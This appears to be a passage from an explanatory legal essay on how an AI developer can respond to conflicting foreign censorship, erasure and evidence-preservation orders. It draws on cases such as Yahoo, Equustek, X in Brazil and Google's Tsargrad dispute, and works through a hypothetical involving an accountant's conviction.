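A developer can ask its own country's courts to declare a foreign order unenforceable, as Google did after Equustek. The court needs a real dispute to decide and power over the opposing party. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo to keep users in France away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia. A federal judge in California declared the order unenforceable, but in 2006 an appeals court dismissed the case. Three of its eleven judges thought American courts had no power over the French groups that had won the order, and three others thought the dispute wasn't ready for a decision. In February 2025 a judge in Florida refused to block Brazilian orders against the video platform Rumble because nobody had properly served them or tried to enforce them in the US. Even a favorable ruling at home can't protect the developer's staff, bank accounts or servers abroad.

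The SPEECH Act, a US law from 2010, gives more certain protection against foreign defamation judgments. American courts may enforce one only if the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law does, or if the defendant would have lost under American law too. The foreign court must also have had a fair basis for its power over the defendant, and the judgment must be consistent with Section 230 where that law applies. An American defendant can sue for a declaration that the judgment is unenforceable before anyone tries to collect. In *Trout Point Lodge v. Handshoe* (2013), a federal appeals court refused to enforce a Canadian judgment against a blogger in Mississippi.

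If the third government's minister won a defamation judgment over the true report of the fraud, the Act would very likely stop the minister from collecting in the US. It probably would not cover the accountant's erasure order, because that order comes from a regulator rather than a court and concerns personal data. However, the Act's broad definition of defamation leaves some room for argument.

American politicians have proposed further measures, but these don't resolve a developer's conflict. The No Censors on Our Shores Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would keep foreign officials who censor Americans out of the country. The State Department announced a similar visa policy that May. In Wyoming, legislators proposed the GRANITE Act, which as drafted would let people and companies in the state sue foreign governments over censorship orders. Such suits would probably fail in most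 cases, because federal law decides when American courts can hear claims against foreign governments. A visa ban pressures officials but leaves their orders in force, and a right to sue a government for damages doesn't forbid a developer to obey it. A Canadian judge who reasoned as the Equustek court did would therefore find that neither proposal creates an American legal duty to publish.

### Moving, paying or leaving

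A developer can sometimes change which company or server an order reaches. This works when the order depends on location, as the Munich ban on storing song lyrics in Germany appears to. It works badly when a court has power over the company that controls the data. Microsoft persuaded an appeals court in 2016 that an American warrant didn't reach emails on its servers in Ireland, but in 2018 Congress changed the law so that location no longer mattered. Closing a local office may not help either. X shut its Brazilian office in August 2024 after refusing to block accounts. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court then blocked X for more than five weeks and took money from the accounts of Starlink, another company Elon Musk controls. X eventually paid its fines and blocked the accounts.

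Accepting a penalty makes sense only if the developer can afford it, has a strong reason to disobey and won't expose its employees to arrest. Google's dispute with the Russian broadcaster Tsargrad shows how far penalties can grow. YouTube removed Tsargrad's channel in 2020 because its owner was under US sanctions. In 2021 a Moscow court ordered Google to restore the channel or pay a daily fine that doubled every week. Obeying the court could have broken American law, and no filter could resolve that conflict. The fines, which later included penalties over other Russian channels, grew beyond what Google could pay. Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's local subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy in 2022. In January 2025 the English High Court barred Tsargrad and two other broadcasters from enforcing the fines outside Russia.

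The last option is to leave the market, which can be temporary. When Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI made it unavailable there and brought it back about four weeks later with more privacy information and a way for Europeans to object to training on their data. Leaving doesn't cancel existing duties, and it is hardly realistic for OpenAI in the United States, where it is headquartered. It also hurts users, so a developer should try court challenges first, except where a government insists on falsehoods.

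### The accountant's case, step by step

Suppose the developer receives three orders in one month. The Irish data protection authority tells it to erase the accountant's conviction. An American court hearing the newspaper's copyright lawsuit tells it to preserve the training files that contain the trial report. The third government tells it to remove the whole affair from answers worldwide.

The developer first verifies each document by confirming who sent it, which law it relies on, which of the developer's companies it names and when the time to appeal runs out. The first two documents are genuine. The third is an email from the minister's press office with no court's name on it, so the developer asks for a written order and changes nothing. Two weeks later a valid court order arrives.

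Next, the developer determines what each order covers. "Erase the conviction" could refer to answers, search results, training files or weights, and it could apply in Europe or everywhere. The developer asks the Irish authority which it means before changing the model. Suppose the authority replies that answers must stop mentioning the conviction when someone in the EU searches for the person by name, and that the developer must erase it from the training files but can leave the weights alone until the next model. The American order covers the report and its copies, and the third government's order has no limits.

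The developer then chooses the narrowest measure that satisfies each order. For users in the EU, it filters the conviction out of answers to searches for the accountant's name and drops the report from those search results. It deletes the name from the files for the next model but leaves the rest of the report. Americans lose very little, since their search tool can still find the original. The developer also copies the unedited report into a sealed archive that only a few lawyers can open, much as OpenAI says it did with the preserved conversations. If a court ordered it to preserve a model's weights, it could likewise lock away a copy and offer users a new version.

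The developer hasn't fully erased the data because it still holds the sealed copy, so it tells the Irish authority about the American order and relies on the exception for legal claims. If the authority rejects that argument, the developer should ask the American court to release the copy or accept other proof of what it contains. While both requests are pending, the developer should keep the copy sealed, because it can delete the file later but can't recover destroyed evidence. It may still face a European fine for keeping the copy.

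For the third government, the developer restricts answers about the affair only in that country while it contests the order, and it tells users there that a court order limits the answer. It refuses to extend the restriction. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (Ridgway, Simon and colleagues, 2025) also advises companies to check whether the foreign law forbids such notices. If this government forbids them, the developer should suspend all answers about the government or withdraw from the country.

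The developer also tells the accountant what it has done, which the GDPR normally requires within a month, and mentions the sealed copy. It tells the newspaper's lawyers about the filter and the change to the training files before making either, so that nobody can later accuse it of destroying evidence. Users in the EU see only the general notice that the developer puts on answers about private individuals.

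The developer can keep a record of each order, the reasons for its response, the date of every change and the test results. Few employees should have access to this record, because it is as sensitive as a block list. A public version can give the number of orders by country and type without naming anyone.

The next step is to contest orders, although the deadlines may force the developer to start earlier. It has little reason to fight the Irish order in its current form, but it should appeal if the authority later demands a change to the shared weights that would affect every country. It challenges the third government's order in that country's courts. If the minister wins a defamation judgment there, the developer can use the SPEECH Act to resist enforcement at home.

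Finally, the developer has to review these measures on a fixed schedule, perhaps every six months. It retests the filter after each model update, lifts any restriction that a court has overturned and checks whether the accountant has returned to handling other people's money. When the newspaper's lawsuit and any appeals have ended, the developer asks the American court to confirm that the duty is over and then deletes the sealed report.
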